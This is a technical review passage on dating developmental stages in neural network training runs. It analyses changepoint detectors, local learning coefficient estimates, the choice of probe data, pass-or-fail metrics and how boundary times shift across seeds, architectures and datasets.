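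An online detector decides as each checkpoint arrives during training, which adds a delay. After 50 checkpoints at the old level, a shift of one standard deviation needs 12 checkpoints at the new level, or about 1,200 steps here, before the improvement exceeds 9.2σ². The detector can still date the change to the earlier step, but anyone who wants to act on it, such as by pausing the run, learns about it late.

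Bayesian online detection tracks the probability of each possible time since the last change. It has no explicit penalty, but the user sets a prior chance that a change occurs at each checkpoint. A chance of 1 in 100 acts roughly like a penalty of 2σ²·log 100, the same 9.2σ² as before. No published work seems to use this method to divide a training run into stages. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) detects changes of task in a stream of training data, not stages of training. A stage detector could still borrow its approach of setting the threshold by bounding the rate of false detections over the whole sequence of tests.

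### Errors that neighbouring checkpoints share

The penalty 2σ²·log n assumes that the errors at different checkpoints are independent. If neighbouring checkpoints tend to have errors in the same direction, the curve drifts up and down in long stretches, and a changepoint method can wrongly report these stretches as stages.

If neighbouring errors have correlation ρ, and the correlation is multiplied by ρ with each further checkpoint, the variance of a long segment's mean is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. This factor is 3 for ρ = 0.5 and 9 for ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, the penalty therefore has to rise from 9.2 to 83, as it would if the noise's standard deviation tripled.

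Researchers often estimate σ from the differences between neighbouring points, but correlation between those points makes the estimate too small. With ρ = 0.8, the estimated variance is only a fifth of the true variance, and the penalty is 1.8 when it should be 83.

Correlation also removes much of the benefit of extra checkpoints. Networks 50 steps apart are more alike than networks 100 steps apart, so their errors are probably more alike too. If ρ is 0.8 at the old spacing, it is about 0.89 when the spacing is halved, and the variance factor doubles from 9 to about 18. The improvement in fit from adding a boundary doubles whether the boundary is real or false. A researcher who doubles the number of checkpoints and raises the penalty only from 9.2 to 10.6 will therefore find more boundaries, many of them false.

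Reusing one random seed at every checkpoint deliberately creates such correlation, because the sampler receives the same noise and, if the batch size is constant, the same batches in the same order. Hoogland and colleagues saw a smoothing effect, but it was barely noticeable except towards the end of training.

The shared errors cancel in the slope, but they cancel least when the network is changing. Suppose one sequence of noise makes the sampler overestimate one direction's contribution by 10%. While the contribution stays at 0.5, the error stays at 0.05 and doesn't affect the slope. When the contribution grows from 0 to 0.5, the error grows from 0 to 0.05 and adds to the slope. If 100 directions grow together, each with its own random 10% error, their errors add up to about 0.5, a third of the fall that defines the stage between 6,500 and 8,500. A different seed would produce a different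 error, and the curve might look just as smooth.

When every point on a curve uses the same seed, smoothness is not good evidence of accuracy. Neighbouring points differ very little, so the usual estimate of the noise level σ, which is based on those differences, is too low. A changepoint method that sets its penalty from this estimate would treat small drifts as significant. To estimate σ properly, the researcher has to repeat the whole curve with other seeds and measure the spread between curves, which multiplies the amount of sampling by the number of seeds.

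### Changepoint methods on real training runs

Researchers have only recently started to publish changepoint analyses of training checkpoints. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) analysed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. At 19 checkpoints, mostly at or near powers of two, Rahbar trained simple classifiers on each layer's activity and fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across layers. The curve's steepness measures how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer to the next. Rahbar then applied PELT to the steepness values, with a minimum segment length of three checkpoints.

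In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT placed a boundary at step 256, where the average steepness rose from 39.57 to 66.02. Rahbar points out that this is well before induction heads form, at around step 2,000. But one checkpoint seems to account for the entire rise. At step 1,000 the steepness was close to 300, the highest value the fit allows, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact of the curve fitting. If the later segment contains the ten checkpoints from step 256 onwards, leaving out that value lowers its average to about 40, roughly the same as before the boundary.

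The boundary also seems to depend on how PELT measured the fit. According to Rahbar, the steepness settled between about 10 and 30 from step 4,000 and recovered slightly at the end. With those values and only one boundary allowed, placing it at step 4,000 would give a lower squared error than placing it at step 256, about 16 times earlier.

In the larger model (1.4 billion parameters), steepness was between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and close to zero from step 4,000, but PELT found no significant boundary. With squared error and one fixed penalty, this drop would be much easier to detect than the shift of 26 in the smaller model. PELT may therefore have used a penalty that grew with the noise in each curve, or a measure of fit that gives less weight to large values. Either way, finding a boundary in only one model is weak evidence that the models developed differently.

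Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, compared two detectors on the same run. They trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and saved checkpoints up to step 30,800, more often early in training. They tested each checkpoint on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 categories of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. For each category, they tracked the gap in predictability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and looked for when the two separated.

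One detector, which they call CUSUM, picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the mean after it and the mean before it. The other uses ruptures, a software package for changepoint detection, with binary segmentation or PELT and a measure of fit that responds to any change in the distribution of values. The average boundary times were:

| Preference between the sentences | Categories | CUSUM | Ruptures |
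|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For the nine categories in which the model's preference changed, the boundaries from CUSUM and ruptures are more than 13,000 steps apart, over 40% of the run. The gap is just as large for individual categories. For one test of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book" against "these book"), CUSUM puts the boundary at step 20,000 and ruptures puts it at step 6,850.

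The formula for CUSUM explains part of this. It leaves out the factor n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), which would give less weight to splits near the ends of the run. A mean over three checkpoints is much noisier than a mean over fifty, so when nothing changes, the largest difference tends to occur near an end. Trimming the ends, as Manna and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Also, if the curve rises in a straight line, the difference between the two means is half the total rise wherever the split is, so noise alone determines the boundary. The reported CUSUM times for individual categories range from step 350 to step 30,000.

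For the 44 categories where Manna and colleagues give individual times, ruptures returns only five different steps: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. They interpret this as the model changing in all these categories at similar times, which may be right. But a detector that considers only every few checkpoints as possible boundaries, a common way to save computing time, would produce the same pattern. Rerunning the detector with every checkpoint as a candidate would show which explanation is right.

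*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) instead fits a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the network is always in one of a few unobserved states and infers from several metrics when it moves between them. Setting the number of states is like setting the penalty, since allowing more states allows more boundaries. The paper also defines a phase transition as a period that contains a lasting change in which way the loss curve bends. This definition puts the transition in the middle of a steep stretch, where the plateau rule has no boundary. For example, a rise spread evenly in log time between steps 8,500 and 17,000 would have its midpoint at about step 12,000, thousands of steps from either plateau.

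### Thresholds and waiting periods

Many studies use a simpler rule and record when a statistic first crosses a threshold. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) dates grokking, a late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, to the first step at which test accuracy reaches 98% for three consecutive evaluations. It requires three because accuracy can swing above and below the threshold when the learning rate is high. This also makes the date depend on the evaluation schedule, since a swing that lasts three evaluations at one spacing may last only one or two at a wider spacing.

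The same paper looks for an earlier warning in the geometry of the loss. The warning starts when a measure of this geometry meets several conditions, one of which is exceeding ten times its baseline. The baseline is the median of the first three measurements. If the measure doubles every 500 steps, lowering the factor from ten to five would start the warning 500 steps sooner and lengthen the claimed advance notice by the same amount, with no change in the network. Evaluating less often also moves the baseline, because the first three measurements then cover more of training.

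*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts transitions in ResNet image classifiers. After each epoch it measures how well each layer separates the classes of images, and it records a transition if any layer's separation has changed since the previous epoch by more than 5% of its initial value. The threshold was the same for three network sizes and several datasets. The paper acknowledges that it used a check based on rankings instead of testing a full range of thresholds.

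One layer is enough to trigger a transition, so a network with more measured layers is more likely to cross the same threshold. If noise alone pushes each layer over the threshold in 1% of epochs, independently of the others, the rule would record a false transition in about 5% of epochs for a network with 5 measured layers and about 40% for one with 50. Measuring less often can also add transitions. A layer that changes by 4% per epoch for ten epochs never triggers the rule when measured every epoch, but would trigger it five times when measured every second epoch.

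## How much does the choice of probe data matter?

A stage detector uses probe data both as examples on which the sampler computes the loss and as prompts for scoring behaviour or attention. For the LLC, adding more data stops mattering beyond a certain amount, but changing the kind of data can move a boundary by thousands of steps. A score built from prompts may not work at all on a model with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

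### The amount of data

To test how many examples the sampler needs for their regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues varied the size of the fixed set from which the sampler draws batches of 1,024. The estimates quickly settled at a constant value as the set grew.

The LLC formula suggests why the size stops mattering. It multiplies the gap between two losses by nβ, so if the two losses come from different sequences, it also multiplies the chance differences between those sequences. Suppose the loss varies from sequence to sequence with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and a researcher measures the checkpoint's loss on N sequences. The error in the estimate is then about

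nβ · 0.5 / √N

A probe set that is large enough at one temperature can be far too small at another. With the language model's nβ of 21.7, a batch of 100 sequences gives an error of about 1.1, and 10,000 sequences reduce it to 0.11. At the theoretical temperature, where nβ is about 72,000, the same 10,000 sequences would give an error of 360. Measuring both losses on the same sequences removes most of this error.

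The regression data are also unusually uniform. Each sequence is a random linear problem with normally distributed inputs, so any two large samples are similar. Text, however, contains many rare patterns. If a pattern occurs in one sequence out of 100,000, a probe set of 10,000 sequences has a 90% chance of not containing it. Each chain for the language model uses 20,000 sequences (200 steps with batches of 100). If every chain draws its own batches, about 82% of the chains will not include the pattern, and in those chains the loss will look completely flat along any weights that matter only for it. We can't tell from the check on the regression transformer whether this affects a language model.

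### Probing with code

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) changed the kind of data. It studied the same type of two-layer language model, which has 16 attention heads, using two modified versions of the LLC. The weight-refined version lets the sampler move only one component's weights, such as those of a single head. The data-refined version computes the loss on a chosen type of data instead of the training mix. Combining the two measures roughly how much information a head holds about one type of data.

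Two second-layer heads in this model, 1:6 and 1:7, are induction heads. At the end of training, their LLC estimates were nearly identical on the training mix, but on GitHub code the estimate for 1:6 was significantly higher. To check this without the LLC, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and looked for the tokens whose loss rose most. For 1:6, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters.

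On the code data, the curve for head 1:7 also bent and peaked several thousand steps before the curve for head 1:6. Disabling one head gave the same order, since the model's remaining improvement in using earlier text coincided with the other head's peak. When the sampler moved both heads' weights together, the peak coincided with the end of the improvement in the intact model. A researcher could therefore report one date or two, depending on whether they measured the heads together or separately.

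The choice of probe data can shift the date of a boundary. Suppose code makes up a share p of the probe data, and a direction in parameter space affects only the loss on code. If its curvature on code alone is h, its curvature on the mix is p·h. With a 10% share, h must reach ten times the curvature threshold for the direction to pass on the mix, so using the mix instead of pure code delays the crossing as much as a tenfold rise in γ would. On pure code, the estimate leaves out directions that matter only for other text.

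The definition of the data-refined LLC assumes that no nearby parameters have lower loss on the chosen data. This is generally false even when the network is at a perfect minimum on the training mix, because the gradients from different kinds of text cancel without each being zero. If code makes up 10% of the mix and the gradient on the other 90% has size 0.1, the gradient on code must have size 0.9. With the language model's γ and nβ, that gradient would lower the estimate by about 3.8, more than twice the fall that defines the stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Moving only one head's weights reduces the problem, because only the gradient in those weights matters.

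Wang and colleagues also used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. The heads' curves on this text and on the training mix were similar early in training, then began to diverge around the stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The researchers took this to mean that the heads were losing information about simple patterns. Further tests suggested that some first-layer heads had begun to support second-layer heads in harder tasks, such as matching nested brackets. Neither curve alone would have pointed to this change, so it can help to compare two probe sets.

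These comparisons depend on the estimates being ranked correctly. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate in transformers, but they have reason to trust the ranking.

### When fine detail in the data makes no difference

Code differs from ordinary text in its most common patterns. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* proves that, under certain conditions, smaller differences than this barely affect the LLC estimate.

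The argument starts from a table of probabilities, with one column for each context and one row for each possible continuation. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, splits the table into a sum of modes. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations and has a strength. In the Pile, for example, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". In the simplest case, where a context is always followed by the same continuation and that continuation never appears after anything else, the mode's strength is the square root of the context's probability. A context with probability one in 10,000 therefore has strength 0.01, and one with probability one in a million has strength 0.001.

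Dropping every mode beyond a cutoff, usually the weakest ones, and taking the closest valid set of probabilities gives a simplified version of the data. The theorem compares two sampler runs from the same checkpoint with the same noise, one on the full data and one on the simplified data. For a constant step size, and leaving out small corrections for finite samples, the two LLC estimates differ by less than

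nβ·Q·A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2·nβ·B

A bounds how much the loss gradients differ between the two versions of the data, and B bounds how much the losses differ. Q bounds the steepness of the loss, and M bounds its curvature. All four bounds must hold at every point the sampler visits.

The formula requires M to be below γ/nβ, so the curvature in every direction must be below that threshold. The paper examines this condition using settings from experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Those settings were nβ = 10 and γ = 300, which put the threshold at 30. The authors found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but the steepest curvature in a small image classifier was about 150. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the threshold to 120.

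Raising the threshold makes the theorem easier to apply but the estimate less informative. When every direction lies below the threshold, as the theorem requires, the LLC estimate may already be close to a measure of steepness. The condition may be stricter than necessary because it also covers directions in which the loss curves downwards, which drive the two runs apart. If the loss curved only upwards, the runs would stay close at much higher curvatures.

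In the two-layer language model, the guarantee is useful for the stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500 only if the full and simplified data give losses within about a hundredth of a nat of each other. With the paper's rough limit of 10 for Q, an assumed M of 2, γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7, the bound is about 83·A + 43·B. If A and B are both 0.01, the two estimates differ by at most 1.3, just below the fall of 1.57 in that stage. The real difference between the estimates could be much smaller than the bound.

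The theorem also needs large batches, which the paper calls a weakness because SGLD is meant to work with small ones. The paper doesn't test the bound experimentally.

Because nβ multiplies both terms, the data must differ less to keep the same guarantee when nβ is larger. The paper describes the temperature as controlling resolution, with rarer patterns contributing to the estimate at higher nβ. A stage in which the network learns rare word pairs might therefore appear at one temperature and not at another. Changing the probe data can have a similar effect. If a context becomes 100 times as common in a specialised probe set, the strength of its mode rises tenfold.

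The result may also explain why LLC estimates are stable at checkpoints that are not minima. If the simplified data contain only the patterns the network has learned, the checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the loss on those data. The paper presents this as more plausible than the checkpoint being close to a minimum of the full loss, but does not claim to have settled the question.

### Scores built from prompts

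Hoogland and colleagues used several scores to check what their language model learned in each stage. Three of these scores show how much the way a score is built can depend on one model.

- **In-context learning score.** This is the model's loss at the 500th token of a sequence minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over 100,000 held-out sequences. It becomes more negative as the model makes better use of earlier text.
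- **Prefix-matching score.** The prompts are 10,000 sequences of 128 random tokens. One token, A, appears once in each half, and another token, B, follows its first appearance. The score is the attention that a head pays from the second A back to the earlier pair.
- **Common n-gram score.** An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The score compares the model's loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams with its loss at the same position in ordinary text.

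The way each score is built suggests what would happen to it on another model:

| Score | New tokenizer | Shorter context | New corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Positions 50 and 500 cover different amounts of text | Undefined below 500 tokens | Changes with how repetitive the text is |
| Prefix matching | Works with newly generated sequences | Works, with shorter sequences if needed | Same prompts |
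| Common n-grams | The list changes and may be empty | Works if n tokens fit | The list may not match the new text |

The in-context learning score changes with the tokenizer even if the model is equally good at using earlier text. Suppose a new tokenizer fits the same text into two-thirds as many tokens. Token 500 then falls where token 750 used to be, and each token carries about 1.5 times as much information, so the loss per token rises. The corpus also matters. Wang and colleagues expected induction patterns to be frequent in code because syntax and variable names repeat. Using code as the held-out text could therefore make the score fall further and cross a fixed threshold earlier.

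The prefix-matching score is the easiest to reuse because its prompts don't come from any corpus, but its written definition seems to contain a mistake. Hoogland and colleagues describe it as attention from the second A to the first A. But to predict B after the second A, an induction head needs to attend to the first B, which is the token Wang and colleagues use when they classify the same heads. A researcher who followed the written definition exactly could give a working induction head a low score.

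Random prompts also hide differences that matter on real text. Both 1:6 and 1:7 scored as induction heads, but code data was needed to show that 1:6 was more specialised. With a larger vocabulary, most randomly drawn tokens would be rare in training. A head might work on common words well before it works on these tokens, and the score would then date its formation too late.

The n-gram score depends most on the tokenizer. The language model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, while GPT-2 has 50,257. GPT-2's vocabulary was built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs, so its entries tend to be common strings. Hoogland and colleagues split every GPT-2 entry into tokens from the smaller vocabulary and, for each n, kept the first 1,000 entries that came out as n tokens. "Linux", for example, becomes three tokens. This method gives no list for a model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, because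 every entry is already a single token. For a model trained on code or another language, the list might contain few of the most common sequences in its training data. Counting common n-grams in the model's training data would avoid both problems, though two models' scores would then be based on different lists.

Even a score based on counts from the model's own training data can become less reliable with a larger vocabulary. Hoogland and colleagues dated the first stage by comparing the model's predictions with counts of which token follows which. With 5,000 tokens there are 25 million possible pairs, so 5 billion training tokens provide an average of 200 observations per pair. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the average falls to only two. Many of the counts would be too small to give reliable probabilities, and the step at which the model seems to match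 them best could shift.

### Pass-or-fail scores

Prompt-based scores often count each answer as right or wrong, which can make a gradual change look sudden. The debate over this effect began with "emergent abilities", tasks that large language models could do and smaller ones could not. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures, such as cross-entropy, and found mostly smooth curves. They also accepted that some real jumps might exist.

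They compared models of different sizes, but the same reasoning applies to checkpoints from one training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail score as the probability that an underlying continuous score exceeds a threshold. The pass rate can change sharply while the underlying score changes smoothly. Long answers strengthen this effect. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows that if a model independently gets each of an answer's k parts right with probability s, the chance of a fully correct answer is s^k.

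Suppose s rises evenly in log time, from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 10,000. The accuracy then reaches each level at these steps:

| Parts in the answer | 10% correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 3,160 | 7,940 |
| 5 | 4,280 | 7,420 | 9,530 |
| 10 | 6,230 | 8,570 | 9,760 |

Going from one part to ten delays the halfway point by more than 5,000 steps. It also makes the change look much more sudden, although the model's progress on each part is the same.

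Later studies found that continuous scores don't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve markedly once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, so right-or-wrong scoring can't be the only cause. But a continuous score can still exaggerate a change. If the log-odds of the correct answer rise steadily, its probability stays low, rises quickly and then levels off.

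*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds. It scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously, rather than as right or wrong. The models' scores still fell into separate clusters, so a right-or-wrong threshold alone had not created them. But this compares different training runs, and a model could reach the better cluster gradually.

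*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is stronger evidence than a jump in one pass-or-fail score, but measures taken from the same output can move together for the same reason. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes within single training runs, both in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the network's internal mechanisms.

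The mix of questions in a probe set can also create or hide a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that combining easy and hard questions can produce an apparent threshold even when progress on each group is smoother. Conversely, if a model learns each of 100 questions abruptly, but at steps spread evenly between 1,000 and 10,000, its average score rises almost in a straight line. A detector run only on the average would find no boundary in that rise, but one run on the 100 separate curves could date every change.

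## Do boundary times stay the same on other architectures and data?

No published study seems to have tuned a stage detector on a testbed, run it unchanged on a different architecture or dataset, and measured how far its boundaries fell from the known times. Published studies compare training runs that differ in things such as random seed, architecture or data, and several of these comparisons also change the sampler's settings. The four-layer transformer test in *From Global to Local* varied the sampler on one training run, so it doesn't fill this gap.

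When a boundary moves between two runs, either the networks changed at different times or the detector placed the same change at different steps. The LLC curve alone can't show which happened, but a second date that doesn't depend on the sampler, such as the step at which accuracy rises, often can. The shift is probably real if both dates move together. If only the LLC boundary moves, detector error is more likely, unless the second measure can't detect the change.

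### New seeds

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model and a regression transformer five times each, with different initial weights and batch orders. They list one choice of ε, γ and nβ for each model, so they apparently used the same sampler settings for every seed. All five language models went through stages LM1 to LM4, and all five regression transformers went through the same five stages. Late training varied more, with LM5 splitting in three runs.

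These results concern which stages appear, not when. The paper plots the curves for the five seeds but gives no boundary times for them, so readers can't tell how far the boundary at step 6,500 moved between seeds. Five runs is also a small sample. If 45% of training runs lacked a stage, all five would still show it about one time in twenty.

The agreement is more informative for the weakest boundary in the regression transformer, the trough at step 320,000, where the later rise in the LLC is smaller than the noise between sampler seeds. If noise alone produced such a rise in half of all runs, all five runs would show it only one time in 32. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but bias remains plausible because the same settings can distort every run in the same way, for example if the loss slopes more steeply at late checkpoints in all of them.

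Two of the regression transformer's four boundaries, including the one at step 1,000, are also clearly visible in the loss, so their agreement across seeds doesn't depend on the sampler. The language model's boundaries are not clearly visible in its loss.

### Runs in which the expected transition never happens

A new seed can also remove the event that the detector is supposed to date. In an unreviewed experiment posted on a forum, one author trained the toy model of superposition with 20 seeds in a single configuration. In about 25% of the runs, the effective rank of the weight matrix (roughly the number of dimensions it uses) plateaued and then jumped from about 1.81 to 2. With so few runs, the true share could be between 9% and 49%.

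In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the network's features had appeared by about step 700, long before the jump, so a researcher who used the LLC to date their appearance would have picked the wrong event.

The author also trained the network on less sparse inputs, for which it keeps only two features and has no such jump. The LLC drifted about three times as much as in the original configuration, and the author concluded that LLC drift doesn't reliably track the formation of mechanisms. That may be right, but the network still learns two features, so some development does occur in this run. The change in sparsity also affects the curvature. An input that is zero 30% of the time is active 2.3 times as often as one that is zero 70% of the time, which raises the curvature along its weights by roughly the same factor.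 If most directions lie below the curvature threshold, the same development would produce about 2.3 times as much drift. The author gives no sampler settings, so readers can't check this.

In a larger sample, many runs also lacked the expected transition. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 small networks to add two numbers modulo 53 and analyzed only the 168 that grokked. A detector that always returned a boundary for the switch to a general solution would have returned a false one for each of the other 332.

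Lakkapragada also trained 60 toy models of superposition to test whether the time a transition takes depends on how much it lowers the free energy. Lakkapragada smoothed the training loss and counted as a transition each segment in which the loss fell by at least 10% of its total fall. The fitted line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when Lakkapragada applied a simpler boundary rule, without smoothing, to the same networks. Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive.

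The sampler was retuned between the two experiments, both on tiny networks, with ε = 0.003 and γ = 5 for the modular networks and ε = 0.0005 and γ = 1 for the toy models.

### Layer normalization, weight decay and extra heads

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, give the most detailed comparison across architectures. Their baseline is a transformer with one layer and two attention heads that learns to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. It goes through three stages:

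- **Initial learning.** Within a few hundred steps the loss falls steeply and the LLC rises.
- **Head overlap.** Both heads handle partly the same numbers, and the loss and the LLC stay fairly constant.
- **Vocabulary splitting.** Each head takes over separate ranges of numbers, and the LLC falls.

The researchers then removed layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard size, or weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, or both. They also changed the number of heads. They retuned the sampler for each variant:

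| Variant | ε | γ | nβ | Threshold γ/nβ | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, two heads | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 56 | 82 | 0.68 | Sorting learned in the first few hundred steps |
| No weight decay | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 56 | 82 | 0.68 | Sorts by step 133; LLC falls from 1,985 to 10,066 |
| No layer normalization | 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 26 | 1.2 | LLC peaks at about 18,000 to 27,000 |
| Neither | 10⁻⁶ | 56 | 30 | 1.9 | LLC peaks at about 391 |
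| Three heads | 10⁻⁴ | 32 | 82 | 0.39 | Extra change at about 5,859 |
| Four heads | 10⁻⁴ | 32 | 82 | 0.39 | Extra changes at about 87,000 and 150,000 |

Without layer normalization, the LLC peaks about 50 times later with weight decay than without it. The sampler's settings can't explain a difference of this size. The threshold is 1.5 times higher in the network that peaks early, which would tend to make a rise in its curve appear later. The delay also appears in the loss, which doesn't level off until step 60,060 in the network with weight decay. That network never sorts perfectly. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that weight decay pushes the weights into simple patterns that can't sort.

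This network also has no head-overlap stage. The researchers identify that stage from the heads' weight matrices, not from the LLC alone, so its absence is a real difference in development. A detector that always reported the baseline's three stages would be wrong here even with a perfect sampler.

Smaller shifts are harder to interpret. The networks with three heads, with four heads and without weight decay all reach their first milestone at step 133. These times may match only because the researchers inspected the same saved checkpoints for each network, which would hide any shift smaller than the gap between checkpoints.

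#### Boundaries set partly by eye

Urdshals and Urdshals placed their boundaries using a combination of signs, including changes in the slope of the loss and the LLC and changes they could see in the weight matrices. They note that a rule based only on peaks and troughs would miss the head-overlap stage.

Under the plateau rule, a flat stretch of the LLC curve separates two stages, but in the list-sorting study it is itself a stage, with a boundary at each end. On the baseline network, the plateau rule would probably put one boundary inside the head-overlap stage, where the list-sorting study has none. Boundary times from the two methods therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same network and LLC curve.

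Some changes didn't appear in the LLC. At about step 5,859 in the three-head network, one head switched from copying numbers to suppressing the other heads' copying. The loss on lists with a different spacing between numbers dropped at that point, but the change didn't show up in the LLC or the training-distribution loss. A detector tuned on the two-head network would therefore miss this boundary unless it tracked something besides the LLC. In the four-head network, the last reorganization, at about step 150,000, produced only a small drop in the LLC.

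#### What retuning does to the comparison

The researchers scanned for values of γ and ε at which the LLC estimate barely changed. The γ scan is more useful, because an estimate that came mostly from directions far below the threshold would halve when γ doubled. If the estimate stays the same, the sampler is probably not just measuring the trace of the Hessian.

The thresholds in the table still differ by a factor of almost five. The variant without weight decay is the cleanest comparison with the baseline because both use the same γ and nβ, and their chains are long enough for γ to determine how far the samples spread.

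With layer normalization, weight growth can lower the LLC estimate even when the threshold and the network's output stay the same. Doubling all the weights that feed into a normalized quantity doesn't change the output or the true LLC, but it divides the curvature along those weights by four. At the baseline threshold, a direction whose curvature falls from 2 to 0.5 this way contributes 0.21 to the estimate instead of 0.37.

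This may have contributed to the fall between steps 1,985 and 10,066 in the network without weight decay, where nothing limited the size of the weights. It can't be the whole explanation, because the loss also fell and the heads began to divide up the numbers during the same period. Repeating the estimates with γ scaled to the size of the weights would show how much of the fall remains.

Urdshals and Urdshals tried three seeds for the baseline, and the number of ranges into which the heads divided the numbers changed by at most one. They did not systematically check the variants across seeds, so part of any small difference in timing between variants could come from the seed.

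### Other training data

Carroll and colleagues kept the sampler's settings fixed while they changed the data. Each training sequence shows examples of one linear task from a fixed set of M tasks. The network can learn ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks, or memorize the M tasks. For intermediate values of M, it first approaches ridge regression and then moves away from it. The researchers trained one network for each of 24 values of M, always from the same initial weights.

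To date the turn, they measured the loss on new tasks and took the step at which it was lowest. This date doesn't involve the sampler:

| Number of tasks M | Step of lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 46 | 3,300 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |
| 362 | 28,300 |
| 1,024 | 145,300 |
| Unlimited | 150,000 (end of training) |

The boundary moves from step 2,570 with 16 tasks to step 14,700 with 128. The loss curves were smoothed with a window whose standard deviation is 20. If the unit is checkpoints, that width covers about 500 steps near step 3,000 and about 1,300 near step 15,000, so smoothing can't explain the shift, though it could easily explain the difference between 32 and 46 tasks.

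The free-energy formula from Bayesian learning theory predicts a delay of this kind, with the switch from the simpler to the more complex solution coming after about n examples, where

n / log n = (difference in LLC) / (difference in loss)

If the LLCs differ by 20 and the losses by 0.01, the switch comes at about 19,800 examples. If adding tasks makes memorizing less advantageous and halves the loss difference, the switch comes at about 42,600. Memorizing more tasks also takes a more complex solution, which increases the LLC difference and delays the switch further. Carroll and colleagues confirmed that the loss gap shrinks as the number of tasks M grows, and that the LLC of the memorizing networks at first rises. The theory describes an ideal learner, so it predicts the direction of the shift better than its size.

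The last rows of the table show that the dating rule can return a date when there is no boundary. With 362 or more tasks, the networks settle on ridge regression and never leave it, but the rule still returns a date because the loss on new tasks has a lowest point. For 1,024 tasks or more, the dates lie between 138,000 and 150,000, close to the end of training. Plotting them against M without checking the loss curves would wrongly suggest a boundary that moves steadily later.

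The size of the shift also depends on how we measure time. The learning rate rose linearly over the first 50,000 steps, so later steps in this period moved the weights more. Step 14,700 is 5.7 times as late as step 2,570, but the learning rate summed over all steps so far is about 33 times as large.

#### What the LLC showed with the settings held fixed

Carroll and colleagues tuned ε and nβ on a small subset of runs and checkpoints, then used the same settings for every value of M. They call this a compromise that keeps the comparison fair. They compared the average loss over the first tenth of the retained samples with the average over the last half. The two differed by under 1% on 16 of 25 test checkpoints and by under 2% on 22. The final checkpoints of networks trained on few tasks looked underconverged.

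Almost every LLC curve had an early plateau and a fall towards the end of training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimate also spiked around when the network stopped behaving like ridge regression. For the larger intermediate values, the spike was weaker or missing, although the loss on new tasks showed the same turn. A detector that relied on the spike would have worked on some datasets and failed on others.

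The sampler may not have caused the failure. When M is larger, the turn comes later and overlaps with the general fall in the LLC. If one part of the network becomes more complex while another becomes simpler, the changes cancel in the total, even if every estimate is exact. The researchers suggest a similar explanation but haven't tested it.

Although the other settings stayed fixed, the chains grew from 1,500 steps in the tuning runs to 4,000 in the final ones. The localization strength was only 0.01, so chain length determined how far the samples spread. With the longer chains, the curvature at which a direction contributes half its full share, averaged over the samples used in the estimate, falls from about 0.47 to about 0.14. A curvature that doubles every 500 training steps would reach the lower value about 850 steps earlier. This matters little for comparisons between datasets, because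 every final estimate used the longer chains.

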